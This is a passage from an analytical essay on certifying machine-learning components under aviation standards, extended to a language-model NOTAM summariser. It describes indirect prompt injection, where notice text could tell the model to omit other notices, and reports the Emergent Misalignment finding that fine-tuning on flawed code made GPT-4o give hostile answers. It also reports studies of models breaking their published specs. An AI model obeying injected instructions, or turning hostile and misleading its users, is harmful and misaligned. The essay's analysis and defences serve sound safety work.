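Another of their experiments resembles fitting a new camera to an aircraft. They trained ten networks to detect an eye disease in photographs of the retina, again changing only the random seed. For the four types of camera in the training data, two of the networks gave probabilities that matched the true frequency of disease about equally well. For a fifth type, which neither had seen, one network's probabilities matched markedly better than the other's. The seed, which no one would think of recording, had decided how each network would respond to the new camera. If the camera had only made the task harder, both networks should have got worse in the same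 way.

Newer work gives some reason to expect closer agreement between trained models. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models disagree less on medical data sets, although the random seed still determines the prediction for some patients. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) studies when models trained on separate samples from the same source will roughly agree on most inputs. Such agreement would make the result of training more predictable for ordinary inputs, but would leave it uncertain for rare ones. Two networks can also agree on a wrong answer.

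However, underspecified training is not always a failure of Intent, because another part of the record may specify what the data do not. Daedalean's written requirements call for a hard surface and clearly visible markings, so a detector that reports a motorway or markings painted on grass violates them. In both cases the record is adequate, but the network lacks Correctness. Intent is in doubt only when pilots need a particular answer that no part of the record supplies.

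Disagreement between models can help engineers find such cases. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) formalises a search for the smallest change in conditions that makes two models that fit the same past data disagree. For Detectors A and B, a similar search might produce an image of a runway under a thin layer of snow. Engineers could show the image to pilots, ask what the display should do, and add the answer to the requirements. The search would miss cases where both models make the same mistake.

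### Features that nobody listed

The ODD is supposed to specify the conditions the data must cover, but it can omit one that matters. Luettig and colleagues met this problem in ADIMA, an experimental system that identifies devices plugged into an aircraft's computer. It passes a series of currents through the device and records the voltages. Light-emitting diodes (LEDs) of different colours produce different voltage curves. One network, an autoencoder, compresses and reconstructs each curve, and a poor reconstruction marks the device as unfamiliar. A second network identifies the LED's colour.

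The researchers measured 20 LEDs in each of four colours 20 times, producing 1,600 curves. They then analysed which conditions might affect the curves, and collected extra data at different temperatures and cable lengths. The temperature data turned out to include a different type of green LED, with a curve much like a blue one's. The second network confused the two colours, and the autoencoder did not raise an alarm because the curve looked like an ordinary blue LED's.

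The original data covered only LEDs of the same type and make. Counting filled cells for temperature and cable length could not have revealed the gap. More curves would not have closed it either, because the measurements hardly distinguish the two devices. Luettig and colleagues conclude that extending the ODD to further devices requires information from outside the measurements. They record the completeness of the ODD as a defeater, a reason to doubt their own argument for Intent, and say it is unclear which parameters and methods of analysis would be enough.

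Researchers in requirements engineering, the discipline of finding out and recording what users need, report similar problems. Luettig and colleagues cite work by Heyn and colleagues on obtaining an ODD from experts in the field. Engineers lack clear terms and ways to assess completeness, they struggle to identify every relevant scenario, and some assumptions are never documented.

Conventional requirements also have gaps, such as the one that made the altitude alert sound throughout every climb. But an engineer who reads the 200-foot rule can work out what the alert will do in a climb, even though its designers never considered one. Nobody can work out from an ODD what a network will do when an unlisted condition changes, because that depends on what the network happened to learn. A reviewer can therefore predict and object to the behaviour that a gap in a written rule produces, but someone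 has to discover what the network does when the gap is in the data.

Companies can discover some of what a component is meant to do once it is in service. According to Luettig and colleagues, developers of autonomous systems use operational data to correct their specifications, with reliable results in normal conditions but poor ones in abnormal conditions. In aviation, this helps to maintain a record after approval, but it does little for an applicant who must show Intent before entry into service.

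### What labels record and what they leave out

ADIMA also has to report whether an LED is healthy. To create examples of worn LEDs, the researchers ran excessive current through some and labelled them "aged". The autoencoder classified 16.5 per cent of the aged LEDs as new and 14 per cent of the new ones as aged. Luettig and colleagues accept both results because the aged LEDs still worked, and a new LED with an odd curve might have a short life anyway.

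That may be sensible, but the system's written requirement allows less than 1 per cent false negatives when predicting health. The system misses that limit by a wide margin if "healthy" means "not aged". If it means "still lights up", the labels don't measure health. They record what the researchers did to each LED, so they don't show whether it will work, which is what a maintenance crew needs to know.

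The researchers could fix this problem by switching on each LED and labelling it according to the result. They would first have to ask the crew what "healthy" should mean and write down the answer, which is why the four-part record includes labelling rules. Without those rules, a reviewer would have to guess which meaning the data set's creators intended.

Even perfect labels do not state how much each mistake matters. The DEEL white paper points out that a car may kill someone if it misses a pedestrian, but usually does less harm if it brakes for an imaginary one. Common loss functions count the two mistakes equally. In landing guidance, a missed runway leaves the pilot without help, while a false detection may lead the aircraft towards the ground. Developers can give false detections a larger penalty, but the size of that penalty is a choice, like the costs behind the ACAS X table, so it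 belongs in the requirements.

Prohibitions are the hardest requirements to express in a data set. Suppose the landing display must never show guidance to a closed runway. Developers can collect 1,000 images of closed runways and label each one "no runway", but each label only gives the correct answer for one image. Nothing in the data shows that the images are all examples of a rule without exceptions. A network that gets 999 of them right has an excellent score even though it has broken the rule. The written requirement also covers closed runways that nobody has photographed.

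The images are still useful for testing that sentence. D'Amour and colleagues use "contract" for an explicit statement of how a model should behave and "stress test" for an evaluation that could prove the statement false, so engineers need the contract before they can design the test.

### Partial properties, monitors and separate channels

Engineers can write down some properties of a right answer without being able to define the answer. An aircraft approaching at 70 knots travels 36 metres a second, or 6 metres between images taken six times a second. If the estimated distance to the runway changes by 50 metres from one image to the next, at least one of the two estimates is wrong. Conventional software can detect the jump and blank the display without its programmer having to define "runway".

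Before approval, engineers can sometimes prove such properties for a whole region of inputs, as researchers did for the collision avoidance networks. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a joint study with Collins Aerospace, investigated how such formal methods could contribute to learning assurance. A proof requires a written property, so applicants benefit more from formal methods when they write down as much of the intended behaviour as possible instead of leaving it to the data.

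Goodloe divides the uses of machine learning into two classes. In the first, conventional methods would work but a learned component is cheaper or performs better, so engineers can derive what it should and should not do. In the second, nobody knows how to build the component conventionally, and Goodloe considers monitoring in flight ineffective because the monitor has nothing to check against. Landing guidance falls between these classes. Nobody can write a rule for finding a runway in pixels, but engineers can derive the jump test from the laws of motion. Goodloe's objection still applies to anything such tests don't cover. For example, a network that steadily tracks a straight canal instead of the runway will pass the jump test on every image.

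Monitors that detect unfamiliar input have a similar limit. ADIMA's colour network misidentified every electric motor and every empty socket, mostly with 100 per cent confidence. The autoencoder detected them easily, with a typical reconstruction error of 0.1 for an unknown device and 0.00006 for an intact LED. But it did not flag the green LED. It detects inputs that look unlike the training data, so it cannot catch errors when an input looks familiar but requires a different answer.

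In 2021 the DEEL working group regarded such monitors as a research topic, with no guarantee of reliability. *A 6 or a 9?* (2025) repeats the concern that models trained to recognise unfamiliar inputs may fail to cover the whole data distribution. In their 2026 report, Paul and colleagues add that, without information beyond the training data, it is usually impossible to tell in flight whether the output for a new input is right.

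System architecture can supply some of that information. The DEEL white paper suggests training redundant networks on different data sets, so that corrupted data in one set do not affect the other network. This protects against failures of Correctness, but not if both groups of annotators follow the same mistaken rule. If the rule is to mark the end of the pavement on a runway with a displaced threshold, both networks will mark the same wrong place. A separate channel exposes a failure of Intent only if engineers build it from a different description of the need. For example, software that compares the visual position with the surveyed start of the landing area would reveal the discrepancy on the first approach.

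### Where validation stops

A company can check its images against the ODD, the ODD against the operational domain, and the operational domain against the judgement of pilots. A critic may conclude that these checks never establish what the component is meant to do, because each relies on the next and the last relies on what the pilots know.

If this objection were sound, it would also invalidate all written requirements. Validation of the altitude alert, too, ends when a pilot reads the requirement and agrees with it. The overarching properties explicitly allow applicants to end the chain of justification there, by assuming that stakeholders know enough to express what they need. An applicant who relies on data is entitled to make the same assumption.

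Experts can judge more from a written requirement than from labelled data. A pilot who reads "warn whenever the altitude differs by more than 200 feet" can think of a climb and object, because the requirement also applies to situations that its writer never considered. A labelled image applies only to itself, so a pilot who spent 56 hours looking at 200,000 of them, at one second each, would learn only whether those labels were right. Experts can therefore check a data set for correctness, in full or by sampling, but data alone cannot establish completeness, the other half of Intent. To judge that, they need something shorter that covers unseen cases, such as the ODD, the labelling rules and the functional requirements.

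Defenders can point to systems that aviation already approves on statistical evidence. The DEEL working group discusses Kalman filters, which estimate an aircraft's position from noisy measurements and depend heavily on empirical data. Authorities accept them in satellite navigation under a standard that was written for that one function and draws on detailed knowledge of satellite and atmospheric errors. Luettig and colleagues describe a similar method for automatic landing. A company that cannot record how far each landing deviates from the ideal can instead fly at least 46 successful approaches, which is enough for 90 per cent confidence that at least 95 per cent of approaches succeed.

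These precedents support using data to show Correctness. They give much less support to using data to define the need, because in both cases someone has already written down what counts as an error. The error in a position estimate is its distance from the aircraft's true position. The landing rules limit how often an aircraft may touch down within 60 metres of the runway threshold. Measurements then show only how often the system errs by these definitions.

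Strict completeness is probably unattainable. Paul and colleagues expect the foreseeable operating conditions of most neural networks to be "unbounded" for practical purposes, and they concede in their 2023 report that it may be impossible to guarantee representative data when conditions vary continuously. They propose that customers, safety engineers, system engineers, AI engineers and regulators specify and agree on the conditions together, each at the level of detail they need. A wider group will notice more gaps but cannot show that none remain, so the applicant has to argue that any remaining gaps are tolerable for the assurance level.

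On balance, data can form part of a record that satisfies Intent, but only in a limited role. The record must use sentences to state the function, the prohibitions and how serious each kind of mistake is. Examples can then explain a concept that users recognise reliably but cannot define. An applicant can test whether a concept is of that kind. If three pilots separately sort 500 photographs of worn runways into usable and unusable, and all three agree on 470, those 470 show what the pilots mean by "usable", and adding them to the record makes it more precise. The pilots have no common view on the other 30, so someone must decide what the system should do in those cases, preferably before an annotator unintentionally makes that decision by labelling them.

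### Telling a failure of Intent from other failures

The fix for a fault depends on which property has failed. The table applies the three properties to a landing system for runways where the landing area starts partway along the pavement. Pilots need guidance to the start of the landing area in the first three rows, and a blank display while taxiing in the last.

| What the record requires | What the network does | Property that fails |
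|---|---|---|
| Guidance to the start of the landing area | Guides to the end of the pavement | Correctness |
| Guidance to the end of the pavement | Guides to the end of the pavement | Intent |
| Guidance to the end of the pavement | Guides to the start of the landing area | Intent and Correctness |
| Nothing about taxiing | Outlines taxiways and distracts the crew | Innocuity, and Intent if pilots had expressed the need |

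More training may fix the fault in the first row. In the second row, more training would only make the network follow the wrong rule more closely, so the company has to change the rule and relabel the images. In the third row, two errors cancel out, so pilots who try the system will be satisfied with it. But the next retraining could remove the network's error and leave the one in the record.

The literature often blurs these distinctions. The 2021 research review *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* sums up Correctness as "do the right things", but the network in the second row has Correctness and does the wrong thing. Paul and colleagues' 2023 argument for Intent includes the premise that the component will handle unusual inputs properly. Only the definition of "properly" belongs to Intent, while whether the component handles them that way is a matter of Correctness.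 The evidence they propose fits Intent better than the premise does, since a reviewer would check the requirements and design documents for a suitable mechanism.

Luettig and colleagues put the training procedure and the network's settings under Intent, although pilots do not need a network to have a particular number of layers. They also list an incomplete ODD among the causes of unintended behaviour that Innocuity must address, which is understandable because the harm appears as surprising behaviour. But an ODD that omits a condition users care about is a defect in the record of intended behaviour, so engineers will not find it by examining the network.

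How much of this question an applicant must resolve depends on the assurance level. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) show in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* that a low-criticality system can meet every objective of the existing standards, given certain assumptions about how its developers work. This is plausible partly because, as Luettig and colleagues explain, DO-178C may require assurance only of the high-level software requirements at level D. An authority can then accept a written requirement for the network's output, along with tests against it, without deciding whether the data set is a good requirement. From level C upwards, the objectives also cover low-level requirements. If the data replace these, someone has to review the data as a statement of intended behaviour.

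## What follows for general-purpose language models

A large language model is a neural network that its developer trains on a vast body of text to predict the next word, then trains further to follow instructions. The same model can summarise a weather report, translate a letter or write code, and nobody fixed a single intended function before training. When data replace the low-level requirements, someone has to review the data, but a company that builds on a large language model usually can't, because another company chose the data and keeps most of them private.

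### EASA's position since June 2026

EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of its Concept Paper on 3 June 2026. According to EASA's announcement, it is the last concept paper planned under the current AI roadmap, and it adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which draws conclusions from explicit rules and facts) and Level 3 systems. The addition of reinforcement learning matters for language models because Issue 02 excluded it and developers commonly use it in the later stages of training.

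The announcement does not mention language models, but *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of the paper's opening chapters, reports that EASA explicitly includes them. In November 2025, Waller had already listed them among the technologies that require guidance, apparently as a hybrid of machine learning and explicit logic.

According to the same blog summary, EASA limits the paper to "artificial narrow intelligence", systems built for specific jobs in defined contexts. Artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical machine that could do any job, "falls outside the boundaries of what can presently be certified". A general-purpose language model can do many jobs, but an applicant may install it to do only one. The model therefore seems to be within EASA's scope when it is used for that one job, but the paper offers no route to approval for its whole range of abilities.

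According to the summary, EASA is cautiously open to off-the-shelf models, under strict limits on criticality and with careful evaluation of their performance. The summary also reports that EASA treats the operational domain (OD) and operational design domain (ODD) as a "proxy" for traceability. An assessor who cannot trace an output to a rule checks instead that the output occurred within the declared conditions. EASA reasons that nobody can verify every behaviour of a learned system, so the applicant should bound the uncertainty and manage what remains.

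None of this is final. The consultation closed on 12 August, but EASA's website still listed the paper as Proposed Issue 3 in early December. The rulemaking was also unfinished in September, when AVweb reported that EASA had yet to respond to comments on its first notice.

### What the FAA's principles imply

The FAA has not published a counterpart to Proposed Issue 03, so an American applicant has to start from the general principles of the 2024 roadmap. A language model with fixed weights would count as learned AI. The planned industry standard for black-box validation might also help, since an applicant can often observe only the inputs and outputs of another company's model.

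The FAA's warning against personifying AI applies most to language models, because they produce fluent sentences in the first person. The agency states that AI "cannot be a copilot", though it can perform autopilot functions. Pilots must understand that a system containing AI is not "another human with whom they can reason or negotiate". A cockpit chat window would encourage that mistake. A pilot who doubts an answer might ask again, get an apology and a different answer, and take the change as evidence that the system had checked something.

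The FAA also wants designers to treat a problem as an AI problem only where AI adds a new risk, and to handle the rest as ordinary automation problems. Pilots who stop reading the originals because a summary is convenient are over-relying on automation, which is a familiar problem, while a summary that includes a plausible runway closure found in none of the originals is a newer kind of problem.

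An avionics company that buys a model remains responsible for the installed system, but the vendor holds much of the evidence about how the model came to behave as it does.

### A notice summariser under learning assurance

Before a flight, pilots read notices called NOTAMs, which report temporary changes such as a closed runway, a crane near the approach path or a radio beacon out of service. A single flight may come with dozens of them, most of which don't affect it. Suppose a company wants to use a language model to pick out the ones that matter and put them in plain English.

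The company can complete the first steps of EASA's procedure as it would for any other component. It identifies the users and their tasks, writes the concept of operations and states the function. The requirement might be that the system shall report every notice affecting a runway, taxiway or navigation aid that the flight may use, and shall report nothing that the notices do not contain. A pilot can read this requirement and point out omissions, such as cranes.

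In EASA's W-shaped process, such requirements come before training and shape it. Here the company starts with a model that has already been trained. The model's developer adjusted the weights so that the model would predict text well and give answers that people or automatic graders rated highly, and neither aim included a measure of missed runway closures. The company can still compare the output with its requirement, but it has no records from the earlier stages of the process, so it cannot show that anyone tried to meet that requirement during training.

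#### Conditions that a table cannot bound

The company can define an ODD for the summariser, but the table describes the form of the input better than its meaning. It might allow 1 to 150 notices per flight, all in English and in the international format. A notice that closes runway 09 and one that closes it only to aircraft heavier than 50 tonnes would fall in the same cell, because they have the same language and format and differ in length by only a few words. A ten-tonne business jet can ignore the weight restriction but not the full closure.

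Notices can also have a combined effect that none of them has alone. If one closes runway 09/27 and another closes the only taxiway to runway 18/36, the airport is unusable, although either notice alone would leave a runway open. A briefing of 60 notices contains 1,770 pairs and 34,220 groups of three. Engineers can write test cases for the combinations they think of, but they cannot express "notices that matter together" as a parameter with a range.

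EASA's proxy is therefore weaker here than it was for the runway camera. Brightness and distance leave out a great deal, but they describe much of what makes a runway image hard. The number and format of the notices are weak indicators of whether the model will interpret them correctly. The model can produce a wrong output well within the declared conditions, for a reason that no parameter reflects.

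#### Training data from somewhere else

The applicant can seldom say even where the model's training text came from. EASA lets applicants who use outside data start from a later stage and explain the earlier ones, but this is little help. For most commercial language models, the applicant has only the finished weights, or access to them over a network, and lacks the knowledge to explain the earlier stages.

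Keeping test data separate from training data is a more practical problem. Old notices circulate online, and the model's developer may have included them in the training text, along with discussions of what they meant. The company can avoid direct copies by testing only on notices that authorities issued after the training text was collected. New notices appear every day, so there are enough to test on. But authorities often reissue a notice almost word for word, for example while a crane remains beside an airport, and the company should remove these repeats from the test data.

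Information the model retained from training can also affect the output directly. If the training text contains hundreds of pages about an airport's old runway numbers, the summary may give an old number instead of the one in the notice. Supplying current airport data with each request reduces this risk, and engineers can inspect and update that data without changing the weights. They still have to test whether the output follows that data.

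#### Where the statistics still work

Generalisation bounds based on a model's size are useless here, but bounds from testing still work. If the company will accept at most one briefing in 10,000 with a relevant notice missing, it needs to test about 30,000 independent briefings without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the system meets that limit, the same number as for the cleared-altitude display. Labelling them would take flight dispatchers 5,000 hours at ten minutes each, which is expensive but not unreasonable.

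Independence is the harder condition to meet, because flights to the same airport on the same day share most of their notices. If briefings succeed or fail together in groups of 100, then 30,000 of them provide only as much evidence as 300 independent ones, and the company can claim a failure rate no lower than about 1 per cent, a hundred times the limit.

With language models, unlike the earlier networks, software usually selects each next word at random, according to probabilities that the model assigns. The same briefing can therefore produce a complete summary on one run and an incomplete one on the next, so one successful test proves little about how the system handles that briefing. Always taking the most probable word removes the random choice, and variety has no value for this function.

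#### Instructions inside the notices

The model receives the free text of the notices and the company's own instructions as one sequence of words, so it could treat a sentence in a notice as an instruction, for example to leave out other notices. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. *Prompt Injection in Aviation NOTAM Assessment* (2026) examines this in almost exactly the same task, using scenarios that two expert reviewers labelled independently. Only authorised offices issue notices, which limits an attacker's opportunities, but those offices often pass on information from others.

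EASA's robustness objective already calls for a search for adversarial cases. The company can try every known wording of such an attack, but it cannot set a maximum disturbance to test up to, as it could for hiss on a recording. It would do better to rely on conventional software. Notices in the international format carry a five-letter code beside the free text, and the code can indicate that a runway is closed. If conventional software reads the code and always displays coded closures, no sentence in the free text can remove them. This does not help with hazards that the issuing office described only in words.

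#### What must stay frozen

The prompt helps determine what the system does, so freezing the weights is not enough. If the prompt is "List the important notices", the meaning of "important" depends on the model's training. A prompt such as "List every notice that affects a runway at the destination or an alternate airport" states the criterion explicitly. The prompt is part of the implementation, even though it reads like a requirement. An assessor must therefore judge the output against the approved requirement, and the company has to control the prompt, the supplied data and the software settings together with the weights. If the company rewords the prompt after a disappointing test, it may need a new test data set, just as if it had retrained the model.

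A vendor may also replace a model that customers reach over the internet. The evidence for approval would then describe a component that is no longer in use. A company can avoid this by installing its own copy of an open-weight model, or by getting a contract to keep one version available.

Some companies would train the model further on aviation text. That could improve its handling of abbreviations, but it can also damage existing abilities, sometimes ones far from the subject of the new data. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with undisclosed security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original gave none. The training data were deliberately bad, so an airline's notices are unlikely to have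 the same effect. The experiment still shows why tests after further training must cover everything the function depends on, not only what the company meant to change.

### Approving the function and certifying the model

The difficulty of approval depends heavily on what the pilots see. Three designs can use the same model for the same job:

| Design | If the model misses a closure | What engineers can verify conventionally |
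|---|---|---|
| The summary replaces the notices | The pilots see no sign of it | Almost nothing about omissions |
| The summary appears above the full list | The closure is in the list, which the pilots may not read | That the list is complete |
| The model reorders the list, and ordinary software puts coded closures first | A coded closure is still at the top, and any other is lower down | That the list is complete and coded closures come first |

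In the last design, a mistake by the model changes a notice's position but never removes it. The safety assessment can use this without any claim about the weights. The company can defend this function, but it gives up the short plain-English briefing that probably attracted it to a language model.

EASA's September 2026 conference paper offers another way to draw the boundary, for tools that approved organisations such as airlines use on the ground. EASA says a tool might not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If safety depends on output that isn't verified like this, EASA wants the tool qualified, with more rigour where the risk is higher. A dispatcher using the summariser can quickly verify that each line matches a notice, especially if the software prints the notice's number beside it. But full verification also means checking that nothing is missing,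 and for that the dispatcher has to read all the notices, so the summary saves no time.

A maintenance assistant avoids some of this difficulty. At EASA's AI Days in 2025, the Lufthansa Group described how it was investigating a troubleshooting assistant based on a language model. If such an assistant suggests that a valve is faulty, a mechanic can test the valve before replacing it. The test takes less effort than finding the fault unaided, so the assistant can be useful even though nobody relies on it blindly. AVweb describes a cockpit decision aid from Kairós Aeroespacial that organises information and compares options, and the company stresses that the pilot still makes the decisions. Whether that lowers the risk depends on how much time and information the pilot has to disagree with the aid.

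According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA's proposed Issue 03 could also let a demonstrable net safety benefit lower the required assurance level by one, within firm limits and never for the most catastrophic failure conditions. If trials showed that crews overlook one relevant notice in 200 when they read the full list, but one in 2,000 with the summariser, the company would have a serious case for the reduction. The same source also mentions "shadow operations", in which a system runs on real data before anyone depends on it. An airline with 500 flights a day would collect 30,000 briefings in 60 days, although they would be worth far fewer independent tests because they share notices. Dispatchers who compare the output with their own briefings might also find needs that nobody wrote down, which would be evidence about Intent.

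An approval of this kind covers one function, with one set of weights and one prompt, in declared conditions. It would not let another company install the same model to recommend a diversion airport. That company would have to write its own requirements and run its own tests, and might be able to reuse only the evidence that the onboard code reproduces the model accurately.

Certifying the model itself would be a different undertaking. Six things must exist before anyone can claim the overarching properties, and for a general-purpose model on its own, only the implementation is certain to exist. The model has no failure conditions in the aviation sense, because the harm from a wrong answer depends on who uses the model and for what. For example, wrongly answering "runway 09 is open" is harmless in a quiz but may be fatal in a cockpit. Without failure conditions, no one can assign an assurance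 level, so no one can say how much evidence would be enough.

Innocuity would be harder still. For the notice summariser, the surplus includes the model's ability to write poetry, give legal advice and translate Portuguese, and engineers cannot locate these abilities in the weights and delete them. They can block access to them by removing the chat window, fixing the prompt and accepting only output that fits a set form. A company that has done all this should ask whether it still needs a general-purpose model. A much smaller network trained only to sort notices would have known training data and fewer surplus abilities. The larger model may cope better with unusual wording, but the company would need test results to show that this is worth the extra work.

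### Behaviour documents as a record of intent

Developers of general-purpose models write down how they want the models to behave, and these documents are the closest thing such models have to a defined intended behaviour. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. OpenAI first published its Model Spec in 2024 and has revised it since.

These documents have some qualities that data lack. They exist apart from any one model, and critics can read and dispute them before training begins. Developers can use them to state prohibitions and priorities, which they could not do with examples alone. OpenAI also illustrates many of its principles with sample requests and good and bad answers, much like a record that uses sentences for the rules and examples for the concepts.

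OpenAI's Model Spec ranks OpenAI's own rules above the instructions of the company that builds a product, and that company's instructions above the user's. Quoted text and the output of other software have no authority by default, so a sentence in a notice that tells the notice summariser to omit other notices should have no effect. An avionics company could copy this rule into its own requirements and test whether the summariser follows it.

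Neither document specifies which notices matter to a flight. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote general rules of conduct for assistants that handle an open-ended range of requests, and left whoever builds a product to define its function. The documents also lack the numbers that a safety assessment needs, such as how often a rule may fail. Anthropic generally puts safety first when aims conflict, but it uses "safety" here to mean that the model should not undermine appropriate human oversight of AI. An aviation engineer who took the word in its usual sense would misjudge what the priority covers.

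Anthropic's constitution poses a further problem for certification. It mostly explains reasons and relies on the model's judgement, with firm rules for a few high-stakes cases. Anthropic accepts that the text leaves questions open, and asks the model to adopt the interpretation that makes the document most coherent in light of its stated reasons. This is a sensible way to prepare an assistant for requests that nobody can list in advance, but an assessor needs a standard that is independent of the model. If the model's own interpretation fills gaps in the standard, checking the model against it becomes partly circular, as it does when the FAA treats the trained network as its own lowest-level requirement.

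Deciding whose needs the document should record is also harder for a general-purpose model than for an altitude alert. Pilots, controllers and safety engineers define the alert's desired behaviour, and they can meet and settle most disagreements. A general-purpose model has users with incompatible wishes, and its answers also affect people who never use it. The developer can consult widely but in the end chooses among those wishes. These conflicts make it much harder to defend the assumption that stakeholders know enough to express what they need.

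#### Conflicts in the text

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for places where model specifications contradict themselves or leave the answer open. They generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two legitimate values, such as helping the user's business and being fair to others. They collected answers from twelve leading models made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and scored how strongly each answer favoured each value. The models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 requests.

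Disagreement between different companies' models proves little on its own, because the companies train them towards different aims. Results from five OpenAI models, which the researchers judged against OpenAI's Model Spec, are more informative. On requests that produced high disagreement, all five models broke the specification together 5 to 13 times as often as on other requests. When every model fails on the same request, a contradictory or ambiguous rule is a more likely cause than an unlucky training run, and the researchers found both kinds of rule in the Model Spec. The models they used as judges also disagreed fairly often about whether an answer complied. In aviation terms, such flaws in the specification are defects of Intent, and training models further towards the same text will not fix them.

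Disagreement between models can show which written rules need revision. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), He, Nadeem and colleagues borrowed methods from law. They had a panel of models apply written rules to 5,000 scenarios drawn from real conversations, and revised the rules on which the panel disagreed. The revised rules produced more consistent judgements. This resembles having several reviewers validate a requirement, but the models may agree on an interpretation that the people affected would reject, so someone still has to ask those people.

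#### Departures from the text

In *SpecEval* (2025), Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues tested whether models follow their developers' published guidelines. They divided the guidelines into more than 100 individual statements, generated requests to test each one, and used language models to judge the answers of 16 models from six developers. Their minimum standard was that a model should satisfy its developer's guidelines when another of that developer's models acts as judge. They found compliance gaps of up to 20 per cent.

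A rate like that would rule out almost any aircraft function, but it does not predict how often the models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the requests to probe each statement. Using related models as judges may also conceal failures, because a judge trained on similar data can misread a rule in the same way as the tested model, just as a test label can repeat an annotator's mistake. Developers have since replaced most of the models in both studies, and newer ones may follow their documents more closely. Better compliance would improve Correctness but would not remove a contradiction from the text.

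### How far aviation's method carries over

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* presents EASA's approach as limiting what a machine may do and applying more scrutiny when the stakes are higher. Nothing in that idea is specific to aircraft. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) also looks to aviation certification for lessons in AI governance. Specification completeness is the problem that general-purpose models make most acute.

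Aircraft makers already use components that nobody designed for aviation, such as commercial microprocessors. They test the processor in its intended role and limit the damage if it fails. Supporters of the transfer can argue that a language model could enter an aircraft on similar terms. But a processor comes with a manual that states what each instruction does, so an engineer can tell a defect from correct operation. The closest equivalent for language models is the behaviour documents, which specify the right answer much less precisely.

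Some certification practices would be useful even where no authority requires them. If a developer records who decided an ambiguous case and why, reviewers can correct the decision before training. Separating Intent from Correctness would also help the developer determine whether to change the written rule or the training when a model refuses a harmless request.

The statistical part of the method transfers less well, because it assumes that nobody is deliberately looking for inputs that make the system fail. If the cleared-altitude display gets one radio transmission in 10,000 wrong, nothing in normal operation deliberately selects that transmission. But a person who wants to misuse a language model can search for a wording that works, then repeat it and share it. A failure rate measured on ordinary requests therefore puts no limit on the rate that an attacker can achieve. Aviation deals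 with deliberate interference through separate security requirements and by restricting access to its systems, whereas a public chat service accepts text from anyone.

Time is another obstacle. Collins Aerospace needed more than a year with the FAA to gain acceptance for one small network at level D, with an existing algorithm as its reference. Developers of general-purpose models often release a successor sooner than that. An airline can reasonably keep an old model in a notice summariser for ten years if it still meets its requirements, but a developer whose customers expect the newest model would have to repeat the assessment with each release, for a list of uses that its customers keep extending.

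The method therefore applies much better to specific functions than to general-purpose models. A hospital that uses a language model to sort referral letters could write down what the model should do, what it must not do and how serious each kind of mistake would be. It could also keep the original letters in view, as the airline does with its notices. None of this requires waiting for anyone to certify the model. The developer could help by publishing what it knows about the training data and keeping each version available for as long as customers depend on it.
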